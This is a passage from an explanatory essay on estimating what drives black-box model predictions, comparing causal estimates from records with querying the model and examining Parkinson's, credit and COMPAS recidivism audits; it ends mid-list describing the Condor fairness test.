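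The researchers checked the results of this test by altering images rather than reporting effect sizes. When they set one of the variables with a large estimated effect to zero and had the autoencoder rebuild the image, it came out badly distorted. The rebuilt image still resembled the original when they set all the variables with small estimated effects to zero.

For an image of a 3, only the variables Z₂ and Z₇ had large effects. The image no longer looked like a 3 when either was zero, but it was still recognizable, though distorted, when only these two kept their values. All six estimators identified the same variables.

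Khademi and Honavar judged the altered images by eye and do not report running the classifier on them. Their check therefore shows that Z₂ and Z₇ affect the image the autoencoder rebuilds, but not that they affect the classifier's label.

The check would succeed even if the classifier did not use the shape of a 3 and instead relied on a faint scanning mark that happened to appear on every image of a 3. Z₂ and Z₇ would still correlate with the label, because they describe the shape and the mark appears with it. Setting either to zero would still spoil the image.

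Classifying the altered images would have been a better test. It should compare the rebuilt image's label before and after one variable is changed, because the autoencoder loses detail and rebuilding alone might change the label. Zero is also a questionable value to use, because an ordinary autoencoder doesn't have to center its variables on zero. Zero might be typical for Z₂ but extreme for Z₇, in which case a distorted image would reveal little about how much Z₇ normally matters.

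The ten summary variables also lose some of the information in the 784 pixels that the classifier used, so two images with the same ten values can get different labels. Unconfoundedness would hold by definition if the table contained all the classifier's inputs, but it may not hold when the table contains only the summaries.

### Parkinson's severity

The third test used real medical data. UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Parkinsons Telemonitoring* (2009) describes 5,875 voice recordings that a device captured in the homes of 42 people with early-stage Parkinson's disease during a six-month trial. Khademi and Honavar took a network that other researchers had trained to predict a clinician's rating of the disease's severity, and estimated how age, gender and 16 voice measurements affect its prediction.

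The table shows the estimates for age, gender and four of the voice measurements.

| Estimator | Age | Gender | Jitter RAP | Jitter DDP | Shimmer APQ3 | Shimmer DDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse probability weights | 15.6 | −1.8 | −4,776 | 4,851 | −940 | 1,066 |
| Covariate-balancing score | 16.1 | −1.5 | −2,714 | 2,536 | 5,119 | −3,724 |
| Nonparametric balancing score | 15.2 | −1.8 | 23,826 | 2,307 | −1,095 | 210 |
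| Boosted models | 15.7 | −1.5 | −3,561 | 3,591 | 1,628 | −1,675 |
| Optimization-based weights | 16.8 | −2.4 | 3,055 | −3,029 | 456 | −349 |
| Super learner | 15.5 | −1.8 | −4,804 | 4,880 | −939 | 1,064 |

The estimates for age and gender are fairly stable. Predicted severity rises with age and is lower for women, whom the data set codes as 1. Khademi and Honavar say the change for gender is proportional to the exponential of the estimate. If they mean a ratio, the severity predicted for women would be 9% to 23% of that for otherwise identical men, which is hard to believe. A difference of about two points on the rating scale is more plausible.

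The jitter and shimmer estimates make no sense as effects on a severity score. The rating scale runs from 0 to 176, according to Gupta's published analysis of the same data, but the estimated effect of RAP ranges from −4,804 to 23,826. In five of the six rows, the estimate for DDP is nearly the same size as the one for RAP but has the opposite sign. APQ3 and DDA have opposite signs in all six rows.

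### Two names for the same measurement

Jitter is the variation in the length of a voice's vibration cycles, and shimmer is the variation in their amplitude. *Voice 2. Jitter*, a manual page for the speech-analysis program Praat, defines the two jitter measurements. RAP compares the length of each cycle with the average of that cycle and its two neighbors. DDP compares the change in length from one cycle to the next with the change that follows.

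If three successive cycles have lengths T₁, T₂ and T₃, the two measurements average these quantities:

RAP: | T₂ − (T₁ + T₂ + T₃)/3 | = | 2T₂ − T₁ − T₃ | / 3

DDP: | (T₃ − T₂) − (T₂ − T₁) | = | 2T₂ − T₁ − T₃ |

Both are then divided by the average cycle length, so DDP is always exactly three times RAP, as Praat's *PointProcess* (2022) confirms. Praat's *Voice 3. Shimmer* (2003) gives the same relation for shimmer, where the measurement called DDA in the Parkinson's data set is three times APQ3.

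The records match these formulas. In the first recording that Gupta lists, RAP is 0.00401 and DDP is 0.01204, while three times 0.00401 is 0.01203. The difference comes from rounding to five decimal places, which can separate DDP from three times RAP by at most 0.00002, whereas the middle half of the DDP values spans about 0.005. APQ3 and DDA also fit the formulas up to rounding in the first ten recordings.

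Apart from rounding, RAP and DDP always change together, so voice recordings can't show what happens when RAP changes and DDP doesn't. Positivity therefore fails, as it did in the credit records where everyone with a stable job owned a home and nobody else did.

Suppose we rescale RAP and DDP to a common range, so that they are equal. A model that adds 75 × RAP then gives the same predictions for every voice as one that adds

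−4,776 × RAP + 4,851 × DDP

The records can determine the sum of the two effects, here 75, but not how to divide it between them. Weighting doesn't help, because no set of weights can remove the correlation between a measurement and a multiple of itself. The estimated sums also vary by method. They are 25 with optimization-based weights, 30 with boosted models, −178 with the covariate-balancing score and over 26,000 with the nonparametric score.

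The mirrored estimates also suggest that Khademi and Honavar rescaled the inputs, although they don't mention it. In the original units, the coefficient of RAP would have to be about −3 times that of DDP for the two to cancel. Gupta fitted an ordinary regression to the patients' recorded severity in those units and got 6,302 for RAP and −1,958 for DDP, a ratio of about −3.2.

Rescaling would also explain the estimates for age, since 16 points per year would be far too much. If each input runs from 0 to 1, the network predicts about 16 more points for the oldest patient, aged 85, than for the youngest, aged 36, when their other inputs are the same, or about a third of a point per year.

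The standard errors in Gupta's regression, 15,680 for RAP and 5,226 for DDP, are more than twice as large as the coefficients, so a reader can tell that the estimates are unreliable. A reader couldn't tell this from the p-values that Khademi and Honavar report, which are all below 0.01 for the effects of RAP and DDP, both with inverse probability weights and with the super learner. One likely reason is that a network's predictions are less noisy than patients' real scores, which makes the standard errors smaller even though the records still can't separate the two effects.

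### When should we trust estimators that agree?

Because the estimates sometimes differed in both size and sign, Khademi and Honavar advise trusting only those effects on which the estimators largely agree.

For the Parkinson's network, this advice works fairly well for finding problems. The estimators disagree about the sign of the effect for ten of the 18 inputs. For five of those ten, including RAP, one estimator gives a significant increase and another a significant decrease. An analyst who used only one estimator might have reported either result with confidence.

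All six estimators agree on the sign and give p-values below 0.05 for six inputs: age, gender, absolute jitter and three other voice measurements. But "largely agree" could also mean a majority vote. That would accept an effect for DDP, because five of its six estimates are positive and three of those are significant, even though that effect can't be determined from the records. It would also accept the probable false positive for f12.

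The six estimators also shouldn't count as six independent pieces of evidence. In the Parkinson's table, the super learner and inverse probability weights give almost identical results, such as −4,804 and −4,776 for RAP. This would happen if the super learner relied mostly on the same kind of linear regression that the inverse weights use, but Khademi and Honavar do not list the prediction methods the super learner combined.

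All six estimates of the effect of absolute jitter are negative, but they range from −13 to −61. In Praat, absolute jitter is the average difference in length between consecutive cycles, in seconds, and percentage jitter is that difference divided by the average cycle length. Both are inputs to the network. If absolute jitter rises while percentage jitter stays fixed, the average cycle must be longer, which means that the voice is deeper. The estimated effect may therefore reflect the network's response to pitch more than its response to an unsteady voice.

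The effect of age looks more convincing, with estimates between 15.2 and 16.8, but all six estimators depend on the same 42 people. A patient's age hardly changes in six months, so thousands of recordings provide at most a few dozen different ages. Estimating the effect of age with the voice held fixed requires older and younger patients with similar voices, and 140 recordings of the same person don't add any. If the table has few such patients, every estimator has to extrapolate, and they may all extrapolate in the same way.

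Khademi and Honavar offer some outside support for their findings on age, gender and several voice measurements, which they say are consistent with earlier medical research. But one of the two studies they cite introduced this data set, so the agreement is partly between two analyses of the same recordings. Even independent medical evidence would be about the disease rather than the network's behavior, which is what the estimates describe.

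An analyst could have found the problem with RAP and DDP without comparing estimators. Predicting each input from the others would have shown that RAP is almost perfectly predictable. Checking the correlations that remained after weighting would also have revealed the problem, but Khademi and Honavar do not report them. The simplest remedy is to treat RAP and DDP as a single input with one estimated effect, and to do the same with APQ3 and DDA.

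## Why not change the inputs and query the model?

Khademi and Honavar write that their method can explain any black box "so long as it can probe the model" with inputs of the analyst's choice. The most serious objection to their approach is that an analyst with this access can experiment by changing the inputs and seeing how the outputs respond, so she doesn't need to rely on observational data.

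Khademi and Honavar could run all three networks they tested. For the artificial data, they could have set f1 to 1 and then to −1 in all 1,000 cases. These 2,000 runs of a small network would have given the true average effect of that change, and they could have checked the six estimators against it.

### Partial dependence and back-door adjustment

The statistician Jerome Friedman introduced this experiment in 2001 as the partial dependence plot. The analyst sets the treatment to t in every record, keeps the other inputs vᵢ as they are, queries the model and averages the outputs:

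PD(t) = (1/n) Σᵢ f(t, vᵢ)

The average causal effect of moving from t′ to t is PD(t) − PD(t′).

Zhao and Hastie point out that this formula is the same as Judea Pearl's back-door adjustment, which gives the effect of an intervention from observational data:

E[Y | do(T = t)] = Σᵥ P(v) × E[Y | T = t, V = v]

Here do(T = t) means that somebody sets T to t. If the outcome Y is the model's own output, then E[Y | T = t, V = v] is f(t, v), and averaging it over the records gives PD(t). The adjusted estimate in the credit example uses the same formula, with mean recorded scores in place of f(t, v). Querying the model and estimating from records are therefore two ways to estimate the same quantity, and they differ in how the analyst obtains f(t, v).

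Pearl's formula is valid if the treatment doesn't affect any of the covariates and the covariates block every back-door path, meaning a path to the outcome that starts with an arrow into the treatment. Khademi and Honavar say that a causal reading of partial dependence therefore requires a structural causal model. But when the outcome is a model's output, both conditions hold if the covariates are all the other inputs, because no input affects another and outside causes affect the output only through the inputs.

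Causal assumptions matter when the outcome is a real event rather than a model's prediction. Zhao and Hastie fitted three models that predict house prices in 506 areas around Boston. In the partial dependence plots, the predicted price changes little with air pollution until pollution reaches a fairly high level, where the price drops. The plots describe the three models without any causal assumptions. To read them as the effect of pollution on actual prices, Zhao and Hastie had to assume that pollution affects none of the other recorded variables and that those variables block every back-door path. Even then, they left open whether the drop is causal.

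### The credit example with 200 queries

In the credit example, the model is 10 + 20A, where A is a stable job and B is home ownership. The analyst submits all 100 applications with B set to 1, and then all 100 with B set to 0. Each time, 50 applicants score 30 and 50 score 10, so both averages are 20 and the effect of home ownership is exactly 0. The analyst needs no propensity model, and she needs a significance test only if she wants to generalize from these 100 applicants to others. Half of the 200 queries repeat scores already in the table, so 100 would have been enough.

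Queries can also distinguish between the three models that fit the records equally well when every applicant has both a job and a home or neither. One query is enough, because an application with a job but no home scores 30 under 10 + 20A, 10 under 10 + 20B and 20 under 10 + 10A + 10B.

The queries also give a separate effect for each applicant. With the earlier model in which the effects of home ownership cancel out, an analyst who looks at the 100 differences before averaging them will see 50 gains and 50 losses. For a continuous input, she can draw one curve per applicant in an individual conditional expectation plot. These individual effects are much closer to what Sarah wants to know than any average.

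### Replacing an input at random

Datta, Sen and Zick (2016), in *Algorithmic Transparency via Quantitative Input Influence*, developed an early method of this kind for decisions about people. They replace one input with a random draw from its overall distribution, keep the other inputs, and measure the change in some quantity of interest Q:

influence of input j = Q(original inputs) − Q(inputs with j replaced at random)

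Q might be the share of women a model approves, or the decision about one person. In the credit example, let Q be the mean score of applicants with a stable job, which is 30. If the analyst replaces their job entries with random draws, half of these applicants lose the stable job and the mean falls to 20. The influence of a stable job is therefore 10, which is half of its full effect because half of the draws leave the entry unchanged. The mean score of homeowners is 26 both before and after the analyst replaces their home entries, so the influence of home ownership is 0.

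Datta, Sen and Zick trained four kinds of classifier on census data and on a survey of young people, once with gender among the inputs and once without. For a logistic regression predicting income, the correlation between gender and the output was 0.218 with gender as an input and 0.215 without it. The influence of gender fell from 0.036 to 0, as it must, because an input that the model never receives cannot change its output. The nearly unchanged correlation shows that an unadjusted association reveals little about which inputs a model uses. The comparison did not include adjusted estimates like Khademi and Honavar's.

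Changing one input at a time can miss the influence that inputs have together. Suppose a model approves only people who are both old and rich. For someone young and poor, changing either age or wealth alone makes no difference. For more than half of the 19,537 people Datta, Sen and Zick evaluated in the census data, no input had any influence on its own. They therefore also replace several inputs together and use Shapley values to divide the joint influence among them.

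Random replacement also misses influence that runs through proxies. Adler, Falk and colleagues (2016), in *Auditing Black-box Models for Indirect Influence*, give the example of redlining, in which a lender leaves race out of its decisions but uses zip codes strongly linked to race. They alter the other inputs until those inputs no longer predict race. For a numerical input such as income, they rank people within each racial group. A person at the 30th percentile of her group gets the median of all the groups' 30th-percentile incomes. They then run the model on the altered records and measure how much accuracy it loses. This requires queries but no retraining. Khademi and Honavar also estimate direct effects, so proxies are no reason to prefer records to queries.

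### Inputs that the model never met

A better reason to use records is that queries can create implausible cases, an objection critics also raise against marginal Shapley values. Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, object on the same grounds to partial dependence and to permutation importance, which shuffles one input among the cases and measures the loss of accuracy. If a model uses both gender and pregnancy, shuffling the pregnancy column produces pregnant men as often as pregnant women.

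Hooker and Mentch simulated an outcome that is a weighted sum of ten inputs plus a little noise. The first five inputs each had a coefficient of 1. When all ten were independent, random forests, neural networks and linear models ranked them correctly. They then gave the first two inputs a correlation of 0.9. The forests and neural networks ranked these two above the other three with the same coefficient, and often above an input with a coefficient of 1.2. The linear models still ranked all the inputs correctly, so the problem arises when a flexible model is trained on correlated inputs.

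A smaller simulation shows the cause. The outcome was x₁ plus noise, and x₂ had no effect on it but had a correlation of 0.9 with x₁. Where there were data, the forests' predictions depended almost entirely on x₁. There were hardly any cases with a high x₁ and a low x₂. To predict the outcome for such a case, a decision tree averages training cases from one end of the data or the other, depending on whether it happened to split on x₁ or x₂. The forests' predictions therefore depended on x₂ in the corners with almost no data, where many of the shuffled cases lay. Neural networks' predictions in these corners varied widely from one trained network to the next.

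These results correctly describe the forest, which does respond to x₂ in the corners, though they are misleading about the data. If no applicant will ever have inputs in the corners, the forest's response there affects nobody, and an average that includes it is a poor summary. But if the lender starts to accept students, or an applicant makes a false entry, the model will score unusual combinations of inputs.

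However, some combinations of inputs are impossible, such as a higher RAP with the same DDP in the Parkinson's data. Querying the network would show exactly what it computes for such a combination, but that doesn't make the result worth knowing, because the result would depend on how training happened to divide the weight between the two measurements.

Hooker and Mentch recommend other ways to measure an input's importance. One is to drop the input, retrain the model and see how much accuracy it loses, but an outside analyst cannot retrain a black box. Another is to draw the input's new value from its distribution given the other inputs, so that the altered case stays plausible. For a continuous input, that distribution is the generalized propensity score, so the analyst still has to model how the inputs relate to each other, which querying was supposed to make unnecessary.

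These alternatives also measure a different quantity. Hooker and Mentch show that, for a linear model, this quantity is proportional to the input's squared coefficient times the variation in the input that the other inputs do not explain. So an input that nearly duplicates another gets an importance near zero, even if its coefficient is large.

Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, keep altered cases plausible in a similar way. They transform each input to follow a normal distribution, predict it from the others, shuffle only the prediction errors and convert the result back to the original scale. If the transformed inputs are jointly normal, the altered cases follow the same distribution as the real ones. RAP and DDP would have no prediction errors to shuffle, so both would get an importance of zero even if the network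 relied on them heavily.

### Accumulated local effects

Queries can stay near the data if the changes are small. Apley (2016), in *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models*, proposed accumulated local effects, which add up many small changes:

ALE(t) = ∫ E[ ∂f/∂T | T = z ] dz, from the lowest value of T up to t

To estimate this, the analyst divides the treatment's range into short intervals. For each record, she queries the model twice, with the treatment set to the upper and lower ends of the record's interval and the other inputs unchanged. She averages the differences between the two outputs within each interval, then adds up the averages. For 1,000 records, this takes 2,000 queries, while partial dependence at 50 values of the treatment takes 50,000.

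Averaging the outputs of cases with similar values of T would also avoid extrapolation, but like the naive estimate, it would mix in the effects of correlated inputs. Taking differences within each record removes those effects.

The price is that the accumulated curve may describe no actual case. Suppose a lender's form contains the income u that the applicant states and the income w that the employer reports, both scaled to run from 0 to 1. The score has a penalty for a mismatch:

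score = 300 + 100u − 300(u − w)²

Suppose also that incomes are spread evenly over the range, and that the two figures agree for every applicant in the table.

| Stated income | Recorded score | Partial dependence | Accumulated local effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 200 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 350 | 325 | 50 |
| 1 | 400 | 300 | 100 |

The accumulated effect rises steadily, as the recorded scores do, because tiny mismatches barely lower the score. Partial dependence falls from 325 to 300 over the upper half because it includes large mismatches. An applicant who earns 0.5 but states 1 would score 325 instead of 350. Partial dependence correctly shows this loss of 25 points, while the accumulated effect suggests a gain of 50. The accumulated effect is wrong here because it adds up small steps by different applicants, and no single applicant can take them all without changing the employer's figure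 too.

This method also doesn't help with yes-or-no inputs. Home ownership, for example, can't change by a small amount, so an analyst still has to query the model about applicants who own a home but have no job.

### Do estimates from records avoid extrapolation?

An analyst who uses only records may still have to extrapolate. Every recorded output belongs to a case that occurred, but the average causal effect, like partial dependence, also includes f(t, v) for combinations that are missing from the records. The analyst's outcome model has to supply those values.

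If we fit a linear regression to the recorded outputs of Hooker and Mentch's forest, using x₁ and x₂ as inputs, it would probably give x₂ an effect close to zero. That would be a good summary of the cases the forest is likely to meet, but a wrong estimate of the average causal effect, because the regression extends a straight line into corners where the forest behaves differently. There the analyst is relying on her own extrapolation instead of the forest's, whereas a query would at least show her what the forest would output. The regression's p-value may not reveal the error, as the small p-values for RAP and DDP showed.

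With weighting, a few very large weights are at least a warning sign. Trimming avoids most of the extrapolation but covers fewer people.

*Influence in Classification via Cooperative Game Theory* (Datta, Datta and colleagues, 2015) proposed a measure that uses only records and does not extrapolate. For a model with yes-or-no outputs, the measure counts the pairs of recorded profiles that differ in only one input and have different outputs. The original credit records contain pairs that differ only in home ownership. If the lender approves scores above 20, both profiles in each pair get the same decision, so the measure correctly gives home ownership an influence of 0.

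If jobs and homes always go together, there are no such pairs, and the measure is 0 for both inputs even though at least one of them matters. An analyst would also have to report the number of pairs, to show whether a 0 reflects no effect or a lack of evidence. Datta, Datta and colleagues acknowledge that a partial data set may contain no suitable pairs. Although the measure needs only records, they avoided this problem in their own test, a study of Google's advertisements, by producing the records in an experiment. They created 1,200 simulated users covering every combination of two genders, three age ranges and two languages.

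So the extrapolation objection gives little support to estimating from records in general. It supports methods that compare only cases with matches in the records, and an analyst who can query the model can apply the same restriction.

### When access is barred, metered or gone

The remaining argument for using recorded data is that many analysts cannot query the model freely. Datta, Sen and Zick note that researchers who test web services from the outside can control only some inputs, see only some outputs and know little about how the inputs are usually distributed. Datta, Sen and Zick's own method assumes full control of the inputs and a data set of realistic cases, which a company or an official auditor is more likely to have.

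A charge for each query is a weaker reason to rely on records. For an average of quantities between 0 and 1, Datta, Sen and Zick give the number of random samples that keeps the error below ε with probability 1 − δ:

n = ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

With 95% probability, 738 samples keep the error below 0.05 and 18,445 keep it below 0.01, whatever the size of the data set. Datta, Sen and Zick used 37,000 samples, and computing average influences took about a second for three of their classifiers and over five minutes for the slowest. An auditor who pays for each query can often afford enough samples to keep the error below 0.05, but with 20 inputs she may need 20 times as many queries.

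A model that no longer exists cannot be queried, whatever the budget. A lender may have replaced the model that rejected Sarah, and queries to the new one would not explain the old decision. Records are then the only evidence, as they are in audits where the company refuses all queries. Khademi and Honavar's approach is most useful in such cases.

### The two routes compared

| | Querying the model | Estimating from records |
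|---|---|---|
| Access | The analyst can submit any input and has realistic cases to start from | The analyst has a table of past inputs and outputs |
| Assumptions | The model stays the same during the test, and the altered cases are worth asking about | The outputs come from one fixed model, the table includes its relevant inputs, and positivity holds or the outcome model is right where it fails |
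| Error | None for the cases tested if the model is deterministic, and sampling error beyond them | Sampling error, plus errors in the weights or the outcome model that more records may not reduce |
| Cost | At least one new query per record for each change tested | No queries, but more modeling and checking |

An analyst who has a table of records and can make a small number of queries can use both. She can first find plausible combinations of inputs that are missing from the records and use some of her queries on them. She can use the rest on a random sample of recorded cases, changing one input in each, and compare the average change in the output with the effect estimated from the records. If the two results clearly differ for the same group of cases, she should rely on the one from the queries.

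## What can be learned when only records of a deployed system exist?

COMPAS is a score that US courts and jails use to estimate how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. Northpointe (now equivant), the company that sells it, keeps the formula secret. Outsiders cannot submit invented defendants to see their scores, so they have to work from records of people COMPAS has already scored. Most of the public research uses records from Broward County, Florida, for 2013 and 2014. *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* (2016), an investigation by the US news organization ProPublica, made these records available.

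### What the public records leave out

COMPAS has one score for the risk of any new crime and another for violent crime. It computes a raw score and then converts it to a number from 1 to 10 by comparison with a local population. Northpointe's guide for practitioners gives this formula for the violence score, where each w is a weight:

violence score = −w₁ × age − w₂ × age at first arrest + w₃ × history of violence + w₄ × vocation and education + w₅ × history of noncompliance

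The last three terms are subscales, which combine answers to a questionnaire. Race is not in the formula. The guide doesn't give the weights, and *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) still describes them as undisclosed.

In *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018) counted how many of the questionnaire items they could work out from ProPublica's data and the county's probation records.

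| Subscale | Items available | Used in |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal involvement | 4 of 4 | general score |
| History of noncompliance | 3 of 5 | violence score |
| History of violence | 8 of 9 | violence score |
| Vocation and education | 0 of 12 | both scores |
| Substance abuse | 0 of 10 | general score |

For the general score, then, the records contain 4 of the 26 items, and for the violence score 11 of 26. (Critics often say that COMPAS has 137 inputs, which is the length of the whole questionnaire. equivant's *Official Response to Science Advances* objects that most of these items assess a defendant's needs and play no part in the risk score.)

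Hidden inputs bias an estimate when they are related to the treatment, and the missing answers about work, schooling and drugs are probably related to every recorded column. For example, a 20-year-old has had less time than a 40-year-old to find steady work, so if an analyst regresses the score on age and criminal history, the age coefficient will include part of the effect of being out of work. The coefficients of race and prior arrests will also include part of that effect.

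The recorded inputs may also differ from the ones COMPAS received. Rudin and colleagues found a man with 40 prior charges, including robbery and battery on police officers, who had the lowest possible violence score. They suspect that somebody entered his history wrongly or left it out. Northpointe later said that COMPAS counts arrests, not charges, which may explain part of the gap because one arrest can produce many charges. But errors do occur, and a prisoner named Glenn Rodríguez lost his chance of parole after his score was miscalculated. He could not show what the score would have been with the correct answer, because he had no way to compute that potential outcome.

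### ProPublica's regression

ProPublica used logistic regression to predict which defendants got a higher score. According to its *Technical Response to Northpointe*, black defendants were 45% more likely to get a higher score than white defendants with the same age, gender, criminal history and later recidivism.

Later recidivism is an odd variable to adjust for, because it happens after COMPAS has produced the score. ProPublica pointed to this adjustment when Northpointe complained that the investigation had ignored differences in how often the two groups reoffend. Later recidivism is only a rough substitute for some of the missing inputs, such as employment, since people without work may reoffend more often.

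ProPublica had also found that COMPAS wrongly labeled black defendants as high-risk more often than white defendants. This comparison can't show that race affects the score, because a rule that ignores race can produce a similar disparity. Rudin and colleagues tried a rule based only on age, which predicts a new arrest for everyone aged 24 or under and for nobody else. Its false positive rate was about 10% higher for black defendants because they were younger on average.

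Northpointe analyzed the same data and, in equivant's *Response to ProPublica*, rejected the conclusion of racial bias. The criminal justice researchers Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp also concluded, in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, that ProPublica had relied on faulty statistics and failed to show bias.

### Recovering the effect of age from the lowest scores

Rudin, Wang and Coker found a way to estimate the effect of age in spite of the missing answers. It relies on the general form of the formula:

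1. Assume that the score is a sum of separate terms, and that only the two age terms can be negative.
2. Assume that at most ages, the records include somebody whose first arrest was the current one and whose subscales are all at their minimum of zero.
3. That person has the lowest possible score for that age, so the lowest score at each age shows the effect of age alone.
4. If the guide's formula is right, a plot of these lowest scores against age will be a straight line.

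The plot was a curve, and Rudin and colleagues estimated that each extra year lowers the raw general score by 0.056 up to age 33, by 0.032 between 33 and 50, and by 0.021 after that. The curve for the violence score bends more sharply, dropping by 0.205 a year up to age 22 and by only 0.025 a year after 48. They fitted these curves to about 100 people for each score, after removing fewer than ten whose recorded age seemed wrong.

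This method needs only a few people at each age whose hidden inputs are zero, whereas an ordinary regression would need either data on all the hidden inputs or hidden inputs that are unrelated to age. That is still a strong assumption, because the records contain no answers about work and education, so nobody can check whether those people scored zero on that subscale. If no 19-year-old did, because none has had time to build up a work history, the lowest scores at 19 would include some points for vocation, and the curve would be too steep among the young even if the age term were a straight line.

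Along this lower edge, age at first arrest also equals current age, so the curve shows the combined effect of the two age inputs. The records of these people are not enough to separate the two effects.

Northpointe's reply gives the finding some support. *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring* (Rudin, Wang and Coker, 2020) reports that the company called the guide's formula an informal description and said that transformations of the variables were beyond the guide's scope. This is close to conceding that COMPAS transforms age, though Northpointe didn't say how. When Rudin and colleagues replaced charges with arrests, they found that the general score depended somewhat more clearly on criminal history, a relationship they had earlier found surprisingly weak.

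### Does the curve explain the race finding?

Rudin, Wang and Coker argue that ProPublica's race finding depends on assuming that age has a linear effect. If scores drop steeply with age and then flatten out, a straight line will underestimate the scores of the youngest defendants. Black defendants in Broward County had a median age of 27 when COMPAS scored them, compared with 33 for white defendants. A regression can then offset this error with a positive coefficient for being black.

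The description of ProPublica's model is not quite right, because ProPublica put age into the regression as three bands (under 25, 25 to 45, and over 45) rather than as a straight line. But the bands are wide enough to cause much the same problem. A 27-year-old and a 33-year-old are both in the middle band, so the regression treats them as the same age, while the estimated curve gives the 27-year-old a general score about 0.34 points higher.

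To test whether race mattered after removing the effect of age, Rudin and colleagues subtracted the age curve from each score and used four kinds of model to predict the remainder from criminal history and age, with and without race. Leaving out race raised the typical error by only 0.008 to 0.014 points, on errors of around 0.5. They hypothesized that COMPAS depends at most weakly on race after accounting for age and criminal history.

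A small change in accuracy can hide a fairly large difference between groups, however. For the violence score, adding race to the linear model lowered the error from 0.472 to 0.463. If we treat race as two groups of equal size, unrelated to the other inputs, that improvement corresponds to an average gap of

√( (0.472² − 0.463²) / 0.25 ) = 0.18 points

Among defendants with the same recorded inputs, scores vary with a standard deviation of about 0.46. With a gap of 0.18 points, if half of the white defendants in such a group score above some cutoff, about 65% of the black defendants do. The calculation is rough, but few people would call this difference weak.

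### An analysis that reached the opposite conclusion

Khademi and Honavar (2019) studied the same county's records as a causal problem in *Algorithmic Bias in Recidivism Prediction*, a year before they proposed their general method for black boxes. The treatment was race, and the outcome was COMPAS's yes-or-no prediction of violent recidivism. Their data covered 3,373 defendants, of whom 1,893 were black. They matched each black defendant to white defendants with similar recorded attributes, then fitted a weighted regression to the matched records. The estimate is an average effect for the black defendants only.

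| Matching method | White defendants used | Odds ratio | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbor | 780 | 2.08 | 0.004 |
| Nearest neighbor with a caliper | 910 | 1.29 | 0.257 |
| Mahalanobis distance with a caliper | 852 | 1.39 | 0.253 |
| Full matching | 1,447 | 1.87 | 0.005 |

Khademi and Honavar prefer full matching, which used the most records and balanced them well. Using it, they estimate that the odds of COMPAS predicting a new violent crime are 1.87 times as high for black defendants as for comparable white ones. They call this strong evidence of racial bias.

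Only two of the four estimates are statistically significant. The other two use a caliper, which limits how different two matched records may be. Khademi and Honavar suggest that the caliper discarded important cases, but their table gives little support to this, because all four methods kept all 1,893 black defendants and both caliper methods used more white defendants than plain nearest-neighbor matching did.

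They also report that the findings would hold even with a great deal of hidden confounding. With full matching, a hidden factor could multiply the odds that one member of a matched pair is black by up to 5.5 before the result lost its significance. But they give similar figures, 7.5 and 8, for the two estimates that were not significant to begin with. The sensitivity test probably compares the matched outcomes directly, without the regression that produced the odds ratios, so it reveals little about the odds ratios.

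The two research groups disagree more about how to describe the numbers than about the numbers themselves. In the rough calculation above, moving from 50% to 65% multiplies the odds by about 1.9, close to the 1.87 from full matching. One group looked at the small gain in accuracy and the other at the average difference. Neither group had the answers about work and education, so they couldn't tell whether the difference came from race or from those answers.

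### What is an effect of race if race is not an input?

If Northpointe's formula is complete, COMPAS has no race input to change, so the direct effect of race on the score is zero for every defendant. Gender likewise had zero influence in the classifiers that Datta, Sen and Zick trained without it.

Suppose a score is 10 + 5J, where J is 1 for people out of work and 0 for everyone else. Among defendants of the same age and criminal history, 40% of the black defendants and 20% of the white ones are out of work, so black defendants score 5 × 0.2 = 1 point higher on average. Without making any arithmetic error, an analyst whose table lacks J will estimate that race adds 1 point, and an analyst who has J will estimate 0. The estimates by ProPublica and by Khademi and Honavar also come from tables with missing answers, so they measure a difference between groups that would shrink or vanish if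 the tables included those answers.

That difference could still be unfair. If employers discriminate against black applicants, race affects the score through employment, even though COMPAS never receives race as an input. To estimate the total effect of race, the analyst must not adjust for employment, or for prior arrests if race affects how often the police arrest someone. All these studies adjust for arrests, which removes the part of the effect that runs through policing.

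People also disagree about which routes count as discrimination. In *The Causal Case Against Algorithmic Discrimination*, Binkyte, Grozdanovski and Zhioua separate explaining variables, which can justify a difference, from proxies, which can't. In their hiring example, an employer may consider an applicant's community service even if it varies with political belief, but has no good reason to consider the applicant's address. Data can't settle whether a question about finding work is an explaining variable or a proxy in a score that may affect whether someone goes to jail.

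### Comparing the algorithm with the people it replaced

A court may care less about the total effect itself than about whether the algorithm made things worse. Binkyte and colleagues propose estimating the total effect of a protected attribute twice, on past human decisions and on the algorithm's predictions, and taking the difference:

Δ = total effect on predictions − total effect on human decisions

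If the two effects are equal, the algorithm has reproduced the old disparity. If the first effect is nonzero and the second is zero, the algorithm has introduced a new disparity.

Binkyte and colleagues tested this on simulated hiring data. The human decisions slightly favored liberal applicants, with a total effect of +0.027, even though employers hired 28.9% of liberals and 37.3% of conservatives. Liberals were poorer on average, and poverty lowered the chance of being hired. The researchers then built several predictors without political belief as an input. One that relied mostly on address had an effect of −0.084, reversing the direction of the disparity. Another, which they describe as fairer, relied on community service and had an effect of +0.081. Their scheme classes this as amplification, so the category alone doesn't show whether a change is an improvement.

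The framework doesn't require access to the algorithm's internals, but in their simulation, Binkyte and colleagues knew the causal graph and could run each predictor on altered applicants. COMPAS researchers have neither advantage. They would also need comparable decisions that judges made without the score. And the records cover only people whom the police had arrested. If race affects who gets arrested, then black and white defendants differ in other ways, and comparing them can't separate the effects of those differences from the effect of race.

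### Condor, a test for rankings that nobody can query

Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, presents a test for the case where an auditor has only a ranked list of people, their relevant attributes X and their protected attributes Z. The test, Condor, asks whether the ranking R still depends on Z among people with the same X:

1. Measure how similar each pair of people is in X, in Z and in rank.
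2. Remove from the similarities in Z and in rank whatever X can predict, including curved relations.
3. Calculate the distance correlation between what remains, a number from 0 to 1 that is zero when nothing is left to explain.
4. Replace Z with random values drawn from a model of Z given X, and repeat the calculation 1,000 times. The p-value is the share of these runs that score at least as high as the real data.

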